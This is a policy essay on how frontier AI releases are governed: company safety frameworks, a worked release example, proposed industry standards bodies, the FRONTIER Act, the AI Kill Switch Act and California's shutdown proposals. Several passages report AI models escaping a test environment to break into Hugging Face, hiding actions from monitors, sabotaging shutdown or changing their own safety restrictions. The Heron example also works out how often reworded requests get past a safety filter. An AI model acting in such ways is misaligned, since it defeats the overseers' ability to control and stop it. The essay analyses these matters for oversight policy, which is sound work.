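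OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest halt clauses. It rates a model "High" if the model could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, for its hacking ability. The rating still allowed a release but required stronger safeguards.

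*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), a press report, linked the clause about rivals to the pressure on companies to release models quickly. OpenAI said it would adjust its safeguards only after confirming that the risk had changed, and that it would announce the adjustment and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. A critic argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the document "isn't much of a commitment" in any case, because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

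These rules may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was working on a new version in August. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would move the decision from release to training.

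A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind's framework requires one before the company releases a model that reaches what it calls a critical capability level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the framework extends the review to large-scale internal use.

In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, if the company could not reduce the risk. A model that adds nothing to what a rival already offers would arguably fall below that threshold. xAI's framework from the same year set numerical limits, including a rate of dishonest answers below one in two on a public test of whether models lie under pressure. Outsiders can check whether a model meets that limit, but the limit is very lenient. xAI also said it might temporarily shut down a system if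 leaving it on would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe.

### One model, from test result to release decision

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model named Heron and wants to sell it. The company's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps.

OpenAI first runs quick, cheap automated tests on Heron. It does well enough on biology questions to suggest that it may have reached the High level. OpenAI then brings in specialists, who might, for example, compare how far people with basic training get in planning a known biological threat with and without Heron's help. The people with Heron's help do much better.

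The staff send these results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI employees. The group can ask for more tests or decide whether Heron has reached the High threshold. It decides that Heron has. Training may continue, but the model cannot go on sale without adequate safeguards.

The next document is a Safeguards Report. Suppose OpenAI has built a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests. Someone who rewords a request 69 times still has about an even chance of getting at least one answer, if each attempt is independent (1 − 0.99^69 ≈ 0.5). OpenAI therefore adds a rule that closes an account after five blocked attempts. This cuts the chance to about 5% per account, so an attacker would need about 14 accounts to get back to even odds. The report also has to cover the security of Heron's weights, because a thief could run the model without any filter.

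The advisory group now judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. It might recommend a release, ask for better evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI's leaders make the decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse it. If the final decision is against release, Heron stays off the market until the engineers improve the safeguards and submit a new report. The company could instead offer it only to vetted biologists.

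Now suppose a rival releases a similar model with no filter while the group is still deliberating. OpenAI could invoke its clause and accept a weaker safeguard, perhaps by allowing 20 blocked attempts per account instead of five. An attacker's chance of success would rise to about 18% per account. OpenAI might reasonably argue that attackers would use the rival's model anyway, but the rival may have made the same argument about another company.

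### The company marks its own work

Heron's path has many checks, but everyone who can stop the model works for OpenAI or sits on its board. The company chooses the threshold, designs the test, judges the result and earns the money if the model goes on sale. This can cause trouble even if no one cheats, because test results are often ambiguous, and people who have spent a year on a product and can see a competitor catching up have reasons to interpret them in the product's favor.

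A company can also change who assesses its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had distributed the team's work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its specialists all reported to the head of safety. On either account, OpenAI was free to reorganise these staff as it liked.

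A company can also change the rules it judges itself by. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six. Its explanation, that rushed tests are worse tests, is plausible, but Anthropic itself judged the lapse harmless and changed the rule after missing the deadline.

Defenders reply that outsiders can correct this without a regulator. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists an outside auditor and an independent board committee among the layers of oversight that the Accord's signatories promised. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangements, which include a secure on-site workspace,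 discussions with employees, a procedure for disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

Anthropic relies more on written disclosure. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and gives at least 200 employees an unredacted version. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes a section to ways its conclusions could be wrong, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes or may notice more often that they are being tested. Anthropic would probably have left that section out if it wanted only to reassure its customers.

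These measures make it harder to hide a bad decision, but they do less to prevent one. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information, although the trust can ask for one at other times. The reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive when the model is already in use. They can publish it but cannot block a release. A separate annual review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

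In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington policy organisation, says that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. She also wants common standards of measurement, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and an obligation to fix what the testers find. An industry could create the first two voluntarily. The obligation is harder to create that way, because a company can ignore evaluators it has invited in, or ask them to leave. Amodei's proposed law would make testing, audits and embedded evaluators compulsory.

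## The case for an industry standards body supervised by government

Outside testers have more influence over a company that cannot dismiss them. Supervised self-regulation would give them this protection by placing them in an industry-funded body overseen by a government agency.

The idea also addresses a weakness in the companies' own safety frameworks, several of which loosen when a rival moves first. If every leading developer has to pass the same test, a careful company loses less by waiting for the result. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have made a similar case in Europe, arguing that industry practices developed alongside government oversight could prevent a "race to the bottom".

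### Hassabis's proposal

The best-known plan comes from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he asked the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers.

The body would first choose a set of benchmarks. A model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. Weaker models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

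Developers would then share each frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could comply by sharing a model two days before launch. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, attempts to get round safeguards, and signs of deception. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with national security tests.

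Developers would help write the tests at first, but a company can train its model for tests it has already seen. Hassabis therefore wants the body to build up its own secret tests and replace outdated ones, perhaps every quarter.

Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger justified one.

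Hassabis wanted the body to start work "before year-end" and to have a board with a majority of independent members, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. But the companies' leaders disagreed about who should have final authority. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that Amodei wanted a federal agency able to block a release from its first day, while Altman preferred a U.S.-led international forum.

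### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation funded mainly by its members' fees, but its power comes from federal law. A firm that deals in securities with the American public must generally belong to it, and more than 3,000 do. FINRA writes its own rules, but most need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, which can also amend or remove rules already in force.

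Suppose a brokerage pushes pensioners into risky investments to earn higher commissions. FINRA examines every firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. When its examiners ask for the brokerage's records, the firm risks losing its membership if it refuses. If the records show a breach, a FINRA panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

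Expulsion is a serious threat because membership is compulsory. An expelled brokerage has to stop dealing with the public, whereas a company expelled from a voluntary body can carry on as before.

Even FINRA cannot always act alone. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling a brokerage through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought the procedure probably gave a private organisation too much government power without supervision.

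### What became of the plan

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By the end of the month the plan had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and a target date of late 2026 or early 2027. Government oversight was a central part of Hassabis's design, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government would have no oversight of SAFA.

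The companies had first wanted federal supervision. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plan by 李, reports that the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private body. The effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

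SAFA would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors and spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but 李 reported that members of the group doubted it had the resources to test increasingly complex models.

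Five days after the first report on SAFA, six companies signed the Accord. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick with self-regulation. As of early December, no one had publicly announced that SAFA had opened, but its target date had not yet passed.

Some campaigners object to the basic idea of an industry standards body. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and others argued that "tech companies cannot be allowed to set their own rules". They wanted the government to write binding standards and require independent audits.

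### Could the body stop a release?

| | FINRA | Hassabis's body at first | Hassabis's body later | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes, by federal law | No | Yes, to release a frontier model in the US | No |
| Who supervises it? | The SEC | The US government | The US government | No government agency |
| What does it examine? | Firms' records and conduct | Models before release | Models before release | Undecided |
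| What can it do about a failure? | Fine, suspend or expel the firm | Nothing specified | Keep the model off the US market | Nothing specified |

The standards body Hassabis proposed could at first only warn a developer that a model was dangerous, and the developer would decide what to do. Later, the body could stop a release, but the government would have to make its test binding, because a private body cannot close the American market on its own authority. Hassabis wrote that this "could quickly follow" once the tests worked. He did not specify who would decide that they worked, and a company that disliked its results would have reason to argue that the tests were not ready.

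A test before release would also miss models that nobody plans to release. OpenAI was using the main model behind the Hugging Face attack only internally, so an examiner would have had no release to delay.

The *Alpine* decision suggests a further limit. If a private body needs an official to confirm its most severe decisions, the public bears the risk from a model already in use until the official decides. The wait does little harm if the model is still awaiting release.

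The industry's existing joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, has even less power, since it cannot stop a member from releasing anything. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to advance safety research, improve tests and build a public library of good practice, according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*.

The Forum has been useful when its members want the same thing. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies used it to share information about Chinese competitors that were extracting results from their models. Each company was protecting its own product. Blocking a member's unsafe model would cost that member money and perhaps send its customers to the others, so members are unlikely to agree to it out of goodwill alone.

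### Independent verification organisations

Another approach replaces the single industry body with several private regulators, each licensed by the government. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield propose that the government set the goal, such as an acceptable level of risk, and that private regulators compete to find the best way of achieving it. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that did poor work.

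California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, proposed a voluntary version. The state's attorney general would choose private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would gain protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. That protection would give companies a reason to take part. But if a body's standards were lax, people harmed by a model it certified would be worse off than if the model had no certificate, because they would find it harder to win compensation.

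At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It has three tiers, which Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
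| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier and give it access to unredacted records at any time |

The yearly audit checks whether a company followed its framework. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Together they would fill a gap in Anthropic's current arrangements, where the annual review covers only procedure.

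If a verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce. The secretary, but not the verifier, could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, first for up to 45 days and then, after a written finding, for 90 days at a time. Unlike Hassabis's test, this process would cover models that a company uses only internally. But it would be far too slow to replace the developer's own controls, since an agent can do a lot of damage in 72 hours.

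The penalties are large enough to matter. A company that neglected one duty could owe up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. The limit is ten times higher for defying an emergency order, and a deliberate violation would be a crime.

#### What counts as safe enough

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. It sets no fixed limit on risk. Suppose a model would bring society $50 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes. Many people would refuse that gamble, especially if the benefits went mostly to others.

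ARI objects that the developer makes this calculation first and also decides whether to release the model, though it credits the bill with letting the government halt deployment afterwards. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the design. He argues that licensed verifiers can keep up with changes in the technology, while detailed technical standards written into law cannot.

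The bill still sets one detailed standard. A model counts as frontier only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and the official in charge may raise that number but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Hassabis's benchmarks would identify it, because they measure what a model can do.

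The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers in the areas it covers, such as transparency and outside audits. In reactions collected by Capitol Releases, one supporter of the bill wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The timing matters because officials would have 180 days to write the main rules, and developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks.

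CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supports the bill's outside reviews. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that the company had also asked Congress for mandatory rules that include evaluations before release. The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it was still there in early September.

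### Difficulties and the supporters' answers

#### Companies would pay their own examiners

Hassabis wants industry to fund the body because good testers and large amounts of computing are expensive. He relies on the board's independent majority to keep the funders from controlling the results. Industries have paid for their own supervision before, and it worked much better in nuclear power than in chemicals.

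An examiner's independence depends heavily on how it is paid. A brokerage pays FINRA but cannot switch to a more lenient examiner. Under the FRONTIER bill, a developer would hire its own verifier, much as banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Verifiers would also have few potential clients. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Congressman Scott Franklin said the bill focuses on a "handful" of companies. A verifier with two clients paying equal fees would lose half its income if one left.

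The bill tries to deter verifiers from being lenient. A verifier would have to disclose its funding and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would lose its licence if the models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a strong reason to document problems. But a licence is usually lost after something has gone wrong, and verifiers are tempted to please their clients from the start. An agency that assigned the verifiers and paid them from a common levy would remove more of that temptation.

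#### Competitors would be acting together

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If three leading developers agreed to hold back a product, a court might find the agreement illegal. 李 also reported fears among smaller companies that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models.

Government supervision is the supporters' best answer to the antitrust objection. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed the exchange's members to fix commission rates because the SEC could review them. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its members to cut their direct lines to two Texas securities firms without giving those firms a hearing. The SEC could not review that decision, and the exchange lost the case.

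SAFA, as reported, looks more like the exchange in *Silver*. It could reduce the legal risk by only publishing standards and letting each company decide what to do about a failed test, but then it could not stop an AI system. Congress could also grant an exemption, which would bring the government back into the plan.

#### Some companies would stay out

Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against an industry body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). 李's account suggests that SAFA's first evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models.

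Hassabis's first answer is that companies will want the "Frontier Lab" label for its prestige, because it shows that their models are among the best. That might attract an ambitious newcomer, but Meta is already well known and has little need for the label. His second answer is a compulsory test for access to the American market, which would be much more effective against any company that sells there. The test would do little about a foreign open-weight model that people can download from a server abroad.

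The body might extend its influence without adding members by certifying auditors. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Meta and Nvidia both signed the Accord, whose six signatories are to hire external auditors by 31 December. If those auditors sought SAFA's certification, its standards would reach companies that had refused to join.

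#### There are few qualified testers

The body may need only about 50 testers. If six companies each release five frontier models a year and every review takes the full 30 days, there would be 900 days of review a year, or an average of about 2.5 reviews under way at once. This estimate assumes 20 specialists on each review.

Finding those 50 is the hard part, because the companies they would examine can pay them more. The same few experts are also in demand elsewhere. Beth Barnes, who founded the research organisation METR, was among the candidates for scientific adviser to SAFA, and METR is one of the four groups that OpenAI has let work inside the company. She might help set the standards for her own organisation's work.

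Hassabis proposes that the standards body pay well, work with federal agencies and the National Laboratories on national security tests, and encourage a market of outside auditors. The FRONTIER bill would let verifiers subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for the result. Both approaches are plausible for tests before release. Monitoring how companies use their models internally would take far more people, because that work does not end after 30 days.

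## The case for a legal power to order a shutdown

A private standards body can warn a developer about a dangerous model, but only a public authority can compel the developer to stop it. Supporters of a legal shutdown power want a statute. It could require developers to keep a shutdown capability, meaning a tested technical means of stopping their own models. It could also let an official issue an emergency order, a binding instruction to restrict or stop a model. A bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 included the shutdown requirement but not the power to issue emergency orders, while the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, includes both.

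### Why supporters want a statute

A company can withdraw a promise without outside permission. Anthropic dropped its broader promise to pause in February 2026, and OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements when a rival releases a risky model. A statutory duty stays in force until the legislature changes it, even when a company wants to drop it. Xavier Becerra, California's governor-elect, said that trust in AI has to come from "verification, not pinky promises", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

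Supporters also complain that no law guarantees a developer can stop its own model. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, made this point in the sponsors' announcement of the AI Kill Switch Act, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). OpenAI can now halt a research job within 35 seconds, but it chose to build that system after an automatic shutdown had failed, and no federal law requires its competitors to build an equivalent.

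A statute would apply even to companies that refuse to join voluntary industry groups. The industry's planned standards body would probably leave Meta out of its first evaluations, but Congress could impose the same duty on Meta as on other companies.

Another argument is that under a purpose-built statute, a company would know in advance what could trigger an order and how to appeal. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, which Lieu's office calls an awkward use of an export law. The argument may persuade even people who distrust government power, since officials without a suitable law may use one written for another purpose.

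In the announcement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that drivers can go fast because their cars have brakes. He expects developers who can shut down their agents to win customers in riskier markets. If he is right, companies already have a commercial reason to build good brakes, so his argument does more to show that brakes are useful than that Congress should require them.

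The announcement also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. This shows support for requiring companies such as OpenAI to have an off switch, but not necessarily for letting the homeland security secretary order a shutdown.

### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. It would give the shutdown power to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA.

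The bill has one test for the AI system and another for the company. A system is "covered technology" if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it runs such a system, offers it to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company that didn't develop the system could also qualify, such as a software firm that sells a product built on someone else's model.

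Because the first test depends on a market price, a model could fall outside the Act without changing. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. If the rent fell to $1.40 an hour, the same run would cost $97 million. The secretary could correct for this when revising both definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. The secretary would also have to consider the burden on small businesses and the importance of a company's work to national security. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

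### What a covered company would have to do

The text before the U.S. House of Representatives would require a covered company to have the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access and shut the system down. The company would have to be able to suspend any account that it or the secretary identified as likely to cause an incident, break the law or breach the terms of service. The secretary would also consider requiring milder measures, such as rate limits, for less urgent risks.

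The bill requires companies to "maintain" these abilities but does not mention regular drills, a weakness that OpenAI's failed shutdown in September showed. The secretary would publish standards for shutting a system down, but companies would not have to follow them.

Four kinds of event would count as a "covered incident":

1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
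2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
3. The system hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Its examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or disobeys its operator where critical infrastructure is involved.

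The company would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Only the second kind of incident requires a minimum level of harm. Read literally, the third kind would include a coding agent that hides one failed test from the software monitoring it, so a company running millions of agents might have many incidents to report. But no incident of any kind counts if it happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.

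### From an incident to an order

Suppose that on 1 March 2027, with the Act in force, a covered company discovers that its customer-service agent has been hiding bank transfers from the monitoring software. The company has until 16 March to file its report, but the secretary can act sooner on information from elsewhere. The secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, decides that an incident has occurred, and orders the company the next day to stop inference. The order has to be proportionate, so if only the payment tool is at fault, disabling that tool might be enough.

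The company must carry out the order as soon as practicable. It must also preserve the system's weights and activity records, warn operators and users as far as it can, and confirm to the secretary that the system has stopped. Officials then verify the shutdown by audit, remote data or a site visit, and the secretary reports to Congress on the incident and the order. The public might learn less, because the bill exempts a company's non-public submissions from freedom-of-information laws.

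If the company thinks the order is a mistake, it has until Thursday 4 March to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., until 1 May. The request to the secretary does not suspend the order, so the agent stays off in the meantime. This makes sense in an emergency, because restarting the system during an appeal could defeat the purpose of stopping it. But a mistaken order could be expensive, and the bill, unlike the FRONTIER Act, sets no expiry date for orders.

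A company without the required shutdown capability could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order could owe up to $20 million a day. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, earning about $1.4 million a day from its system, the larger penalty would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could keep operating and pay the penalty with about 15% of its revenue. In that case, the secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, and defying a judge can bring further penalties. Fines would require notice and a hearing, and minor or technical violations would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days of discovery.

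### Would the Act have applied to the July attack?

Lieu's office says that the bill addresses the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, but the drafters probably did not have the attack in mind. The copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack.

#### The exclusion for testing

The bill might not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because it excludes structured testing and OpenAI said that the attack "occurred during an internal evaluation", as Roll Call reported. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out this problem. The government could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the models had left theirs by the time they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that the bill also excludes "other structured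 testing", which the bill does not define. A court could reasonably accept either reading.

Excluding tests makes sense because researchers deliberately try to get models to hide their actions or resist shutdown in tests, and a developer that had to report every resulting failure might run fewer of them. Congress could keep the exclusion but specify that it ends when a model affects anything outside the test environment.

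#### A model that has earned nothing

The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. An unreleased model has no customers, so it may have no revenue. Even a model on sale can fail the revenue test in its first year. A model launched in March 2026 would have earned nothing in 2025, and its 2026 revenue would not count until January 2027, when the developer may already have replaced it.

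The government could respond that the revenue test applies to companies. OpenAI might qualify as a covered entity through an older product. All its expensive models would then fall under the Act, because whether a system is covered technology depends only on its cost. The bill's repeated phrase "such technology" allows both interpretations.

The secretary could settle the revenue question by rule, but not the testing question. Roll Call reported that CISA would also decide which security incidents count, but the text allows changes by rule only to the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology". Congress would therefore have to amend the exclusion.

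#### An order that comes afterwards

The secretary can issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". A system that hides from its monitors has already caused an incident, even if nobody has been harmed. But the condition leaves out dangers that testers find before anything goes wrong, so convincing evidence that a model could help someone build a biological weapon would not be enough. The bill also fits the June episode poorly, because researchers had found a way round the safeguards of one of the Anthropic models, and the list of incidents does not include that kind of weakness.

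In July, an order would probably have come too late to stop the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. If it had learned of it the same day, its report would have been due on 5 August, long after the intrusion ended. An order could still have kept the models switched off while investigators worked. The FRONTIER Act suits the case better in two respects. It covers internal use, and it lets the commerce secretary act on an imminent catastrophic risk.

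### California's SB 1047

The idea of legally requiring a shutdown capability predates the July attack. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, as well as some expensive modified versions. Before training a model, the developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. It also had to write down the conditions under which it would do so, and to take account of the disruption a shutdown might cause to critical infrastructure.

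A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the finished model and any modified versions, as long as the developer controlled them. Wiener added that limit after developers of open-weight models objected that they could not switch off copies on other people's computers. The bill would also have required yearly audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, according to the California Legislature's digest. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year, much as the homeland security secretary would under the AI Kill Switch Act.

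SB 1047 would have addressed one of the federal bill's weaknesses. Its shutdown duty began before training and did not depend on revenue, so it would have covered an expensive research model that nobody outside the company could use. But SB 1047 gave no official the power to order a shutdown. The attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. R Street Institute's *California's AI contradiction* quotes his complaint that the bill would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions", and his demand for rules grounded in "empirical evidence and science". He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, which would leave the public with a false sense of security.

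None of these objections concerned the shutdown duty itself. The July attack weakens the first objection, because a model did serious damage before its developer had released it for any purpose. The warning about smaller models is still a good reason to revise the threshold regularly, as SB 1047 would have allowed.

Newsom asked a group of experts to suggest better rules. Their 2025 report supported whistleblower protections but did not mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*.

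### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over what the department asked for, which could include a model's weights. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

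This would control entry to the market without creating a separate power to stop a model already in use. The bill makes deployment depend on taking part in the programme, but it sets no standard that a model must meet. Officials could therefore find that a model was dangerous and still have no clear power under the bill to keep it off the market.

The programme would still fill a gap in the AI Kill Switch Act, under which a homeland security secretary deciding whether to stop a model would have to rely on the company's own report and whatever other agencies knew. Officials who had already tested the model would be better able to judge the danger and choose a proportionate response. The bill would also require the department to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with options as drastic as nationalisation to manage the development of superintelligence.

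### Newsom's order and what his advisers recommended

Two years after vetoing the bill, Newsom revived parts of it in executive order N-9-26, which he signed on 18 September 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order gave the Government Operations Agency and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services until 16 November to recommend changes in the law, but it did not create a shutdown power.

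Mills (2026), in *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*, lists the four subjects they had to consider:

- placing independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies
- having an outside body check the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments
- requiring an emergency shutoff that outsiders can test
- adding loss-of-control events to the incidents that companies must report

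Mills also explains why a shutoff test has to check more than whether the model has stopped responding. Abruptly cutting off a complex system can corrupt data and leave some processes running, and investigators need the records afterwards.

*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names four outside advisers: Gillian Hadfield, who proposed competing private regulators for AI in 2019; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor; and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer. Reich said the sandwiches in an AI developer's cafeteria get more oversight than its models do.

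On 18 November, California Governor Newsom's office published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would need verified plans for containing and stopping their models. The state would set minimum safety standards, and independent testers would examine models during training, development and deployment.

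Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of Khari Johnson's report for CalMatters, describes a shutdown power that applies when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The developer, which can act faster, would go first, and the state would be the fallback. The power would do little in a case like the July attack if the developer was willing to stop its models but had not noticed what they were doing.

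Other recommendations address that problem more directly. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down, whereas the federal bill would only require them to maintain that ability. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days. If OpenAI had learned on 21 July of its part in the attack, it would have had to tell the state by 23 July. Stronger whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees, who may know about a failure that the company has not reported.

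At a state senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The report also suggests that state officials might assign the auditors. The state would license them and could withdraw a licence from any that lacked independence or expertise.

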